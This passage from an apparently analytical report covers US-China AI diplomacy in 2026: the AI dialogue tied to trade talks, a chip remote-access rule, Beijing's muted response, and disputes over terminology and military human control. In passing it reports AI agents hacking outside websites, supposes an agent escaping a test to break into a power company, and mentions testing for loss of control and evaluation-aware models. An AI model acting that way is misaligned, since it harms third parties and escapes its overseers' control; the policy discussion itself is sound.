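The round took place later that month in the United States, during trade talks led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. On 24 September, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already met about AI in Geneva two years earlier,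 outside that mechanism.

The spokesman listed what the trade teams had discussed, including tariff cuts and a new trade council, but mentioned AI in only one sentence, without details. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report, Bessent said much more on CNBC. He and He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue, with an emergency line for AI incidents, he said, and they wanted to discuss risks such as AI agents getting out of control and attacks by non-state groups. The two governments confirmed the dialogue and the emergency line when Xi visited Washington that month.

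Beijing put the AI dialogue under the trade consultations instead of practicing issue separation, which means discussing AI risk in one channel and chip controls in another. This has some advantages. He Lifeng is senior and meets Bessent regularly, and neither government had to build a new institution. Chinese officials also have less reason to protest as they did in Geneva, because they can complain about chips in the trade session and discuss hotlines in the AI session. The Commerce Ministry's account of the September talks does not mention a protest.

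The drawback is that the AI talks now depend on the trade talks. If either government walks out over tariffs, the officials who would run the AI dialogue stop meeting too. The arrangement also encourages a bargain that neither government has announced, in which Beijing would offer to cooperate on safety in return for chips.

### What the November rule changed

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology". Earlier rules had mainly controlled where chips went, so a Chinese company could get around them by renting servers in, say, Malaysia and sending its training data there over the internet. According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press story, Chinese companies used rented capacity in Southeast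 Asia to train models on Nvidia chips that they couldn't buy.

The new rule requires data centres outside the United States to get American approval before they provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that companies will pass the chips on to China. Chinese companies can still use data centres in the United States, and they can rent capacity in other countries for systems that recommend content.

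The Institute for Progress had expected a large share of China's computing power to come from overseas rentals. The rule threatens that supply, though its effect depends partly on enforcement. Investors thought the rule would hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. On 17 November, shares in Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) fell 6.8 percent, while those of the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9 percent.

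Reuters later reported estimates from people close to two developers, according to am730's *AI｜路透：美國加強防堵 中國智譜及Kimi延遲推出新模型*, a Hong Kong account of the Reuters report. Moonshot, which relies heavily on computing power rented abroad, expected a complete cut-off to stretch the time between its major models from six months to twelve or more. That could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around the middle of 2027. Zhipu had hoped to finish training its GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, and the limits could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

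If computing power alone determines how long a company takes to develop a model, losing a share *s* of that power raises the time from *T* to *T* / (1 − *s*). Losing one third turns six months into nine, and losing half turns six months into twelve. Moonshot's estimate therefore implies that it would lose about half of its computing power, which is plausible for a company that depends on foreign data centres more than most companies do.

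The calculation leaves out the chips needed to answer the company's existing customers. Suppose a company splits its computing power evenly between customers and training, then loses a third of the total. If it keeps serving customers as before, training falls from a half of the original total to a sixth, and a six-month project takes eighteen months. In practice a company would cut its service, find better methods or rent elsewhere. Moonshot was looking into European data centres and Chinese processors, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg. European data centres that use American chips may need American approval too, however.

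The rule isn't the only cause of the delay at Zhipu. GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters (the numbers that developers adjust in training), was due in November and was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. In the meantime Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a quarter of the size, which the company claimed could match much larger models.

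These reports seem to conflict with the claim by experts in the Global Times that the rule wouldn't hold China back. Both accounts could be partly right, because a country can keep developing while two of its leading companies fall six months behind. But if the losses are as large as Moonshot fears, Beijing had more reason to retaliate over this rule than its newspapers suggested.

### From the dinner in New York to the summit in Shenzhen

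Relations looked good a few days before the rule. On 10 November, Bessent and China's ambassador, Xie Feng, both spoke at an anniversary dinner in New York. Xie called 2026 a milestone year and asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences properly, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). He also offered more cooperation on trade, technology and exchanges between people. Bessent said he wanted a channel for AI alerts and a way to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

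Beijing responded to the rule through two ministries on 17 November, the day after its release. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of economic coercion, overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls, suppressing China's high-tech industries, and interfering with trade between China and other countries. He promised "necessary measures". The reference to other countries was new and well aimed, since the rule puts companies in five other countries under American licensing and Beijing wants those countries on its side.

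The Commerce Ministry sounded both harsher and more willing to talk. It expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures only if the US "persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. It also asked Washington to settle the matter through consultation. The condition allowed Beijing to do nothing for the time being without appearing to back down. Both ministries said that the rule broke an understanding between the two leaders, which let them complain about it without personally blaming Trump two days before he was due to arrive.

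Neither ministry, in the statements as reported, mentioned the dangers of AI or the AI dialogue. The full text in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) is about trade, market rules and supply chains. The Foreign Ministry had also made the charge of overstretching in October, when Washington banned its government agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese model. None of these statements includes Fu Ying's argument that American restrictions themselves threaten AI safety, although the ministries had a good occasion to make it.

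On 19 November Xi spoke about AI twice. In the morning he opened the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged the broad application of AI. His passage on AI contained no warning. He also asked for a "nondiscriminatory environment for cooperation" in science and technology and for stable supply chains. These requests echoed the complaint about US containment, but so mildly that the United States could have agreed with them all.

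When Xi met Trump the same day, he made his appeal for human control of AI and, in the Xinhua wording that Rediff quoted, spoke of preventing security risks. Press accounts of the meeting do not quote him on chips. Within a few hours, Xi had presented AI to Pacific leaders as a source of growth and to Trump as a shared risk. Both are long-standing Chinese positions, and each suited its audience.

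The Chinese record doesn't go as far as the agreement on military decisions that Bessent announced afterwards. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xi may have agreed to it during the talks, but Beijing has not publicly committed to it, and no one has explained how either side could check the other's compliance.

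Military contacts also continued. Officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The talks began the day after Beijing threatened countermeasures over chips.

### Did Beijing retaliate?

China's suspension of its ban on mineral exports was due to expire on 27 November, and Beijing's easiest way to retaliate was to let that happen, which would have restored the ban. Instead, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension on 24 November, one day after Washington added another company, Megaspeed, to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips that American authorities suspected of helping Chinese customers get restricted technology, and it has denied wrongdoing, according to HeadTopics'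 *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

Chinese and American officials also held their first talks on farm trade under the new trade council on 23 and 24 November. UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* reported that the Chinese side called them candid and constructive. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20 percent rate for China. Beijing asked for dialogue and reserved the right to respond.

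By 1 December Beijing's tone had hardened, though it had still not announced countermeasures over the chip rule. The US government had just warned American companies about growing risks in China, and the Commerce Ministry responded with a list of grievances going back to the Busan truce. The list included more than twenty measures by the American communications regulator, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, and the rule on rented computing power, which the ministry called an attempt to suppress (*daya*) China's AI development, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. Xi had used the same word in March 2023 but avoided it in Shanghai.

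Beijing may have retaliated without saying so. The Commerce Ministry put export controls on legged robots with civilian and military uses at about this time, according to a headline on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Tougher rules on Chinese investment abroad also took effect on 1 December. Both measures could make business harder for American companies. But China has been widening such controls for years, and reports of the ministry's 1 December statement do not show it linking either measure to chips.

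Before the summit, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. On 24 November, the legal scholar Abiri, writing for the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the dialogue as upcoming and proposed that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have said afterwards whether they held, postponed or cancelled the round.

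This round may have taken place quietly, since officials had said little before the September round too, and Mao Ning had refused to confirm that one two weeks in advance. But both governments announced the September round soon after it ended, and by early December neither had announced this one. If Beijing did postpone it, that would be the first known case of the chip controls interrupting talks on AI safety, and it would have happened privately while Xi was still publicly calling for cooperation.

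### Why the reaction stayed mild

One explanation for the calm is that Chinese officials have settled into different roles. Xi talks to foreign leaders about shared risks while spokespeople attack particular American rules, so a fight over chips needn't affect what Xi has said about human control. This fits the week of the Shenzhen summit well, but the division is less neat over a longer period. Xi himself accused the West of containment in 2023 and criticized overstretching in July 2026. Guo Jiakun warned about AI getting out of control in September and condemned economic coercion in November. The Commerce Ministry delivered both messages in a single statement in July. Rank and audience seem to matter more than ministry, with Chinese officials saying less about chips the closer they are to an American president.

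The other explanation is that Beijing was protecting the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027. It wanted lower tariffs, and Xi was hosting one summit with Trump in November and expecting another in Miami in December. The comparison with December 2024 supports this. In both cases Washington widened its chip rules soon after, or just before, the two leaders discussed human control of AI. Beijing banned mineral exports in 2024, when there was no truce, but kept them going in 2026, when there was one. Other things had also changed, including the US president, so two cases can't settle the question, but the difference in Beijing's response is large.

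The truce does not fully explain why China engages on AI safety. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the 2023 chip rules and joined talks in Geneva in 2024, when there was no truce to protect. Beijing has reason to keep warning about AI whatever Washington does, because the warnings require it to give up little and help it with governments that worry about the technology. The truce better explains why Beijing held back its trade weapons and probably why it has a regular AI dialogue at all, since the dialogue grew out of the same summits as the truce.

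Official channels can break down, as those on climate and arms control did in an earlier political freeze. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else, "other than maybe Taiwan". If he is right, chip controls are close to being enough to make Beijing give up a channel it values, and a truce with a fixed end date is a weak safeguard against that. Beijing extended the suspension of the mineral ban by only two months, a period that Bonnie Glaser, in comments to VOA, linked to the end of the tariff deal.

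January will therefore be a better test of the two explanations than November was. If the truce lapses and He Lifeng and Bessent still meet about AI, the safety talks do not depend on the truce. If the trade teams stop meeting, the AI dialogue has no other meetings scheduled, and Beijing would have to decide whether to arrange separate ones.

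## How does Washington read the message?

If the trade truce lapses, Washington will also have to decide whether the AI dialogue is worth keeping. That depends partly on why American officials think Beijing warns about AI. Some think Beijing wants to write the world's AI rules, get chips, or slow American developers. Others think the warnings point to a real danger that both countries face, or at least offer a chance to learn how China's AI work is going. More than one of these views can be true. Each implies something about how Beijing will behave, so its conduct since 2023 helps show which are right.

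### A bid to write the rules

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest official statement of the first view. The White House published it a few days before the Chinese plan with the similar name. Its section "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" lists the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and the UN's telecommunications agency among the bodies that have proposed rules or strategies for AI. It objects that too many of these efforts call for burdensome regulation, promote "cultural agendas" at odds with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

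Only the last objection concerns China, and it has nothing to do with Xi's Initiative or the dangers of AI. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* noted the same imbalance and concluded that Washington seemed more annoyed by regulation than by Chinese influence. In response, the White House planned to have the State and Commerce departments use America's position in these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* supported that aim but criticized the plan for describing partner countries mostly as customers or obstacles.

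Two months later, the two governments put their positions to the UN Security Council. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said that AI must remain under human control and that its military misuse could lead to disasters. In the same speech he opposed decoupling, severing supply chains and overstretching national security, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting on 24 September 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, spoke next. He said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI, and he listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress.

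Kratsios rejected Ma's call for global governance and ignored his complaint about restrictions. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, linked the administration's opposition to global rules with its doubt that AI is dangerous enough to need them. Kratsios repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

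Beijing is building institutions, as one would expect if it wants to lead in writing the rules. At the APEC summit in South Korea in November 2025, after Trump had flown home, Xi said that WAICO could set governance rules. Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) described these as his first comments on the proposal. He announced WAICO's creation the following July.

This is the best supported of the American readings, but so far the plan linked to WAICO promises services more than rules.

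A government that wants to write the rules can also be sincere in its warnings. Washington has a similar ambition. CSIS noted that its July 2025 executive order on AI exports aimed at worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. Kratsios's position also makes the White House's remedy harder to carry out, because American diplomats who reject global governance outright will have trouble persuading other countries to keep China from leading it.

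Beijing doesn't deny wanting a say in the rules, but says they would belong to everyone. Ma told the Council that the UN should play the central role. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry gave the same answer on 16 November 2026, the day after the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. She called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to ideological lines and exclusive groupings, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, which is hostile to the Communist Party.

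### A lever on chip controls

Sihao Huang read the Initiative in 2023 as an attempt to resist the chip rules, and American commentators have since warned against trading chips for safety promises. If Beijing talks about safety mainly to get chips, it would probably bring up chips whenever the two governments discuss AI risk, make its cooperation depend on getting them, and buy them quickly when it can.

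Chinese officials raised the restrictions at the Geneva talks in 2024, but apparently not when Trump and Xi agreed to start the AI dialogue in May 2026. "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV, according to Reuters' *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. This is the American account of one meeting, and the subject may have come up in another form, since Greer added that the 15 to 17 American chief executives who attended had talked about their own companies' issues.

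China's chip buying fits the lever theory badly. The Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, and by May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba and Tencent, but none had been delivered. Chinese companies could have used the chips, since shortages of computing power had forced many Chinese AI services to ration access. But Reuters reported that Chinese policymakers worried about becoming more dependent on American suppliers. Greer called the purchase a "sovereign decision" for China and said that Beijing sometimes sees American technology as a threat to the growth of its own industry. Six months later, Bessent still described a lack of orders.

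A narrower version of the theory is still plausible. Beijing may want Washington to give up the power to cut off supplies, even if it doesn't want many second-best chips in the meantime. It would then complain about every control but buy few chips, which is roughly what it has done.

Some American supporters of the controls would refuse the trade whatever Beijing's motives are. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said it was a "safe assumption" that China's armed forces and intelligence services would use any technology with both civilian and military uses. In his view, Chinese technology companies lost the ability to refuse when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public life, and those that already sell cloud computing and cybersecurity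 to the Chinese state would sell it AI too.

Reuters reported a similar argument from hawkish members of Congress and other former Biden officials, who said that selling advanced chips would help China catch up and further its military ambitions. If they are right, even a sincere promise from Beijing on safety would not justify selling it the chips.

Beijing says publicly that the controls break market rules and that the two sides should settle the matter through consultation. It has not openly offered to cooperate on safety in return for chips. The November 2026 rule gave it an obvious occasion to make such an offer or to threaten to withdraw from the AI talks, but it did neither in public.

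### A brake on the leader

Bessent told CNBC during the May summit that the United States had to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. He did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, a Reuters report.

He did not accuse Beijing of acting in bad faith, but a listener could easily go further and conclude that China wants rules because they would hold back the country in the lead. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* noted that Trump often warns that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

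Two facts count against the idea that Beijing promotes AI safety to slow the United States down. It has not welcomed proposals for a slowdown, and its interest in safety has not faded as Chinese models catch up. When Amodei and other American executives called for slower development in September 2026, the Global Times dismissed his essay and the Foreign Ministry spoke of fear-mongering.

The gap between Chinese and American models has also narrowed. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models were about 15 percent behind on standard tests early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Over the same period, Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue and an emergency channel, and Xi gave his strongest warning about losing control of AI. This fits Xiaomeng Lu's view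 better than Bessent's. Lu thinks China worries more about advanced AI now that it is close to building it.

Bessent could reply that test scores overstate Chinese developers' abilities. He accuses them of copying American models, and he said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips. Beijing may also consider itself further behind than the scores suggest. If so, his explanation would hold for now, but nobody could check it against the published gap any longer.

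The loudest calls for a pause in 2026 came from Americans. VOA reported that in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She was reacting to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, not to anything from Beijing. Beijing treated Amodei's plan as a way to keep China behind. Officials and newspapers in both countries have therefore been quick to see a safety proposal from the other side as a trick to hold their own country back.

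### A narrow interest in common

Bessent also believes the two countries share some dangers, and he has expressed both views in a single interview. In May he announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to repair their systems, which helps explain why the Treasury secretary was leading talks about AI. In September he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

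Both governments could gain from a channel they trusted, which would let Washington explain an AI accident before Beijing retaliated. They would not need to agree about chips to set one up. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States and could not tell whether the American government had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, raised this kind of case after OpenAI's agents hacked into outside websites. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report.

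American analysts mostly favour starting small. At an October event at Brookings, covered by China Daily, the institution's Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which each government would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, evaluating models that can tell they are being evaluated, and building sandboxes that can contain them. Neither country would have to accept a binding limit in return.

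TC260 also described these problems in the third version of its Framework, so engineers on both sides would have something concrete to discuss.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was more cautious. Asked whether arms control was a suitable model for now, he said "the short answer is no", because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

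If the common interest is real, Beijing should keep working on these problems whatever happens over chips. The record is mixed. Beijing agreed to the dialogue and the emergency channel in September, and Xi asked Trump to cooperate on AI three days after the November rule. But the channel was not yet working in mid-November, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters.

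Chan and Sheehan had hoped that the November round, which neither government has confirmed, would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents.

Even if the channel opens, officials will have to agree on when to use it. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked AFP who would sit at each end of the channel and whether the text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash.

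Beijing accepts a common interest and describes it more warmly than Washington does. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries may compete but can cooperate even more. But Beijing does not accept, at least in principle, that the danger is unrelated to chips. In Shanghai, Xi put AI risk and the overstretching of national security in the same paragraph, and TC260 listed export controls among the risks of AI. In practice, Chinese officials have still let the talks go ahead.

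### A source of information

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends the talks on different grounds. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, she said that talking to Chinese officials is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" in AI and learn what its successes and failures are. She also asked whether Washington wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former senior officials thought even dialogue for its own sake would help American security.

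This argument doesn't require Beijing to be sincere. A Chinese delegation that came only to complain about chip restrictions would still reveal which ones hurt most, and one that asked detailed questions about runaway agents might reveal that Chinese developers had similar problems. Bessent, who makes a milder version of the argument, wants more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

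American officials can already learn a good deal without talks. Chinese developers publish many of their models, and in its 2025 plan the White House told a government testing centre to evaluate rival countries' systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Talks could add information that published models don't provide, such as how Chinese officials judge the danger, what happened in undisclosed accidents, and what developers are testing in their laboratories.

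Outsiders can't tell whether the talks have produced any of this, and Beijing says very little about them in public. It has not answered Chu's argument directly, but her remark about exploiting vulnerabilities gives Chinese officials a good reason to be discreet.

China's state security minister regards two American models as possible threats, so his government presumably also wants to know what they can do. This makes an exchange of information possible if each side thinks it is learning about as much as it gives away. Chan's piecemeal approach suits such an exchange, because either government can stop if the other gives nothing back.

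### Talking in one department, restricting in another

The Trump administration has not chosen among these readings. Instead, it treats the AI talks and the chip controls as unrelated issues.

The division is partly between departments. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks, and the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. In May, when a reporter asked about the H200 approvals, Bessent said he had no knowledge of them and that Commerce made such decisions. By November he and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had disagreed about chip restrictions, but Bessent played this down, saying everyone was following Trump's instructions, according to The Straits Times.

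Bessent himself does not fit this split quite so neatly. In September he told a House committee that he "manages the relationship with China on AI". At the same hearing, he said that Chinese models "distill" from American ones, "which is a polite scientific word for steal", and that it was very important to keep advanced chips from other countries. He added that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology. Yeni Şafak reported the hearing in *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*.

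In November he again took both positions. He had promised exchanges with China on testing advanced models before release. On 20 November, four days after the new chip rule, CNBC asked him how the United States could work with China on limits and still win the race. He called these "two very different" things, according to another Epoch Times report, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He said of the race, "We must stay ahead," and said the agreement with Xi had "nothing to do with competition".

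In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and wrongly said that any AI-based attack came from them. OpenAI had admitted that its own agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. His error matters for the dialogue because an emergency channel is most useful when each government accepts that an accident could start on its own side.

By separating the talks from the controls, the administration can hold talks without weakening the controls, and Beijing can attend without accepting them. Chan thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him "more leeway" to approve the discussions, but considered a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty very unlikely. The arrangement still leaves each side with a problem. American officials want Chinese developers to be open about how they test models while accusing them of theft, and Chinese officials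 have to cooperate on safety with the government that limits the computing power their companies use.

Trump's statements seem to conflict too. On 19 November he told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi met him later that day and asked that AI be kept under human control. *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

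After the summit, however, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China. He told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported.

These statements are easier to reconcile if "globalist" is the important word. Trump objects to rules made by international bodies, but objects less to an arrangement that two leaders negotiate and either can leave. Kratsios had left room for this at the Security Council in 2025, when he rejected bureaucratic management but praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". Beijing wants both kinds of agreement, so it can accept the bilateral talks while still arguing for UN rules and spreading its message elsewhere.

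The White House also works with allies on restrictions. The declaration that Mao criticized on 16 November came from Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. Its signatories promised to act together against "economic coercion" and to keep sensitive technologies from "hostile actors". The declaration doesn't name China, and the State Department said at the launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. Two days after the signing, the Chinese Foreign Ministry also used the phrase "economic coercion", to describe the new American chip rule.

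### "AI" or "super intelligence"

The two governments use different names for the subject of their talks. In September 2026, a Trump executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as the administration's term. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House wrote in a fact sheet that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry described nearly the same outcomes but used the term "AI".

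| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks agreed in September 2026 | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Emergency contacts | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| The name | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | The ministry continued to say "AI" |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Humans must be involved, as Bessent announced on television | Xi asked that AI remain under human control; no military limits recorded |

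Several news reports accepted the White House's account that Trump and Xi had agreed to the new name, including Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. VOA, which the US government funds, has since used the American term when reporting Chinese statements. Its report on the Pax Silica declaration said Mao Ning had called for "SI" to benefit all humanity, while Tseng quoted her as saying "artificial intelligence". Readers therefore need the Chinese texts to know which term Beijing accepted.

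Some of America's partners have not adopted the name either. Tseng noted that, according to a footnote in the Pax Silica declaration, some signatories call the technology artificial intelligence.

China has reason to avoid the term "superintelligence", since Trump uses it to claim US leadership. He told the leaders in Shenzhen that "Americans invented SI" and called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

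The new name also makes the risks harder to discuss. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which don't yet exist. Wang used it that way in his November essay when he wrote that it was hard to imagine humans controlling something a thousand times smarter than they are. The administration's usage also covers chatbots that help with homework. Officials at a "super intelligence" dialogue could discuss bank security, military drones or machines that might one day escape human control, and the public could not tell which from the title. The Chinese word *anquan* causes a similar difficulty, although it has a long history and the American term was a political choice.

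### The agreement on military decisions

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement is the only detailed one, and it is ambiguous. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he spoke only of launching a "major military operation".

If the agreement covers any decision, a person would have to take part each time an AI system selects a target. If it covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could order an attack and then let drones choose their own targets. Bessent did not say what makes an action major.

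Beijing had already publicly gone further than the narrower version. Ma told the Security Council in 2025 that countries should prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, so it is a little surprising that the Chinese government did not record the military agreement. Xi may have thought his general appeal for human control was enough, or may not have wanted to limit China's armed forces in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and a requirement for human involvement could slow those decisions.

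The American government has not put the agreement in writing either, and it has been moving towards more autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in military systems, but Congress has not passed them.

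Liao supported the idea of clear limits, saying that without them commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Until American and Chinese officers have worked through some, neither side will have much basis for deciding which actions are major enough to need a human.

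## Do other governments accept the message?

In securitization theory, a claim about a threat succeeds only if its audience accepts it. Washington was never likely to accept that its own chip controls endanger anyone, and Beijing addresses much of its message to developing countries. Many of them have signed texts promoted by China that call for wider access to AI and mention its risks in general terms, but these texts contain very little of China's complaint about US containment.

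### The UN resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI. It had more than 140 sponsors and passed by consensus, according to *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The United States supported it, though support at the UN can range from sponsoring a text to not objecting to it.

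Three months earlier the Assembly had adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 70 countries must have sponsored both that resolution and China's. Neither is binding, so a government could sponsor both without committing itself to much. The long list of sponsors for China's resolution therefore doesn't show that those governments preferred Beijing's view of AI to Washington's.

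In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states resolved to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries. They encouraged training, joint laboratories and technology transfer, but the transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so any government or company can refuse. They wrote of "equal opportunities" where the Initiative had claimed equal rights to develop and use AI, and added that countries should respect intellectual property.

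The resolution uses none of the Initiative's terms for American restrictions, and does not mention monopolies, coercive measures, exclusive groups, supply chains or chips. The only "barriers" in it are those faced by groups such as women, the disabled and the poor. Its closest thing to a complaint is a line expressing concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI's development. Chinese diplomats can take this to mean export controls, while the US government, which does not accept that its controls break international law, can take it to mean hacking or theft.

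The Assembly also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, used similar language the same day to criticize US policy. He told reporters that he appreciated the "positive role" of the United States in the process, then attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu called the rule a sanction, said it would divide the world's standards and rules for AI, and said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. The resolution's sponsors had not endorsed this complaint.

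The final text doesn't show whether other governments struck out harsher wording or Chinese diplomats left it out to win sponsors. China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports four rounds of consultations before the adoption. Either way, Beijing accepted a text without the complaint in return for consensus, a year before it published the Action Plan, which said almost as little about restrictions.

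The warning about AI is fairly weak too. The Assembly noted that systems without adequate safeguards could pose "potential risks and challenges". It left out military AI and did not mention loss of control. The South Centre (2024), a research body of developing countries, summed up the resolution as an effort to build capacity and make AI ethical, equitable and beneficial to all.

### WAICO's members and mandate

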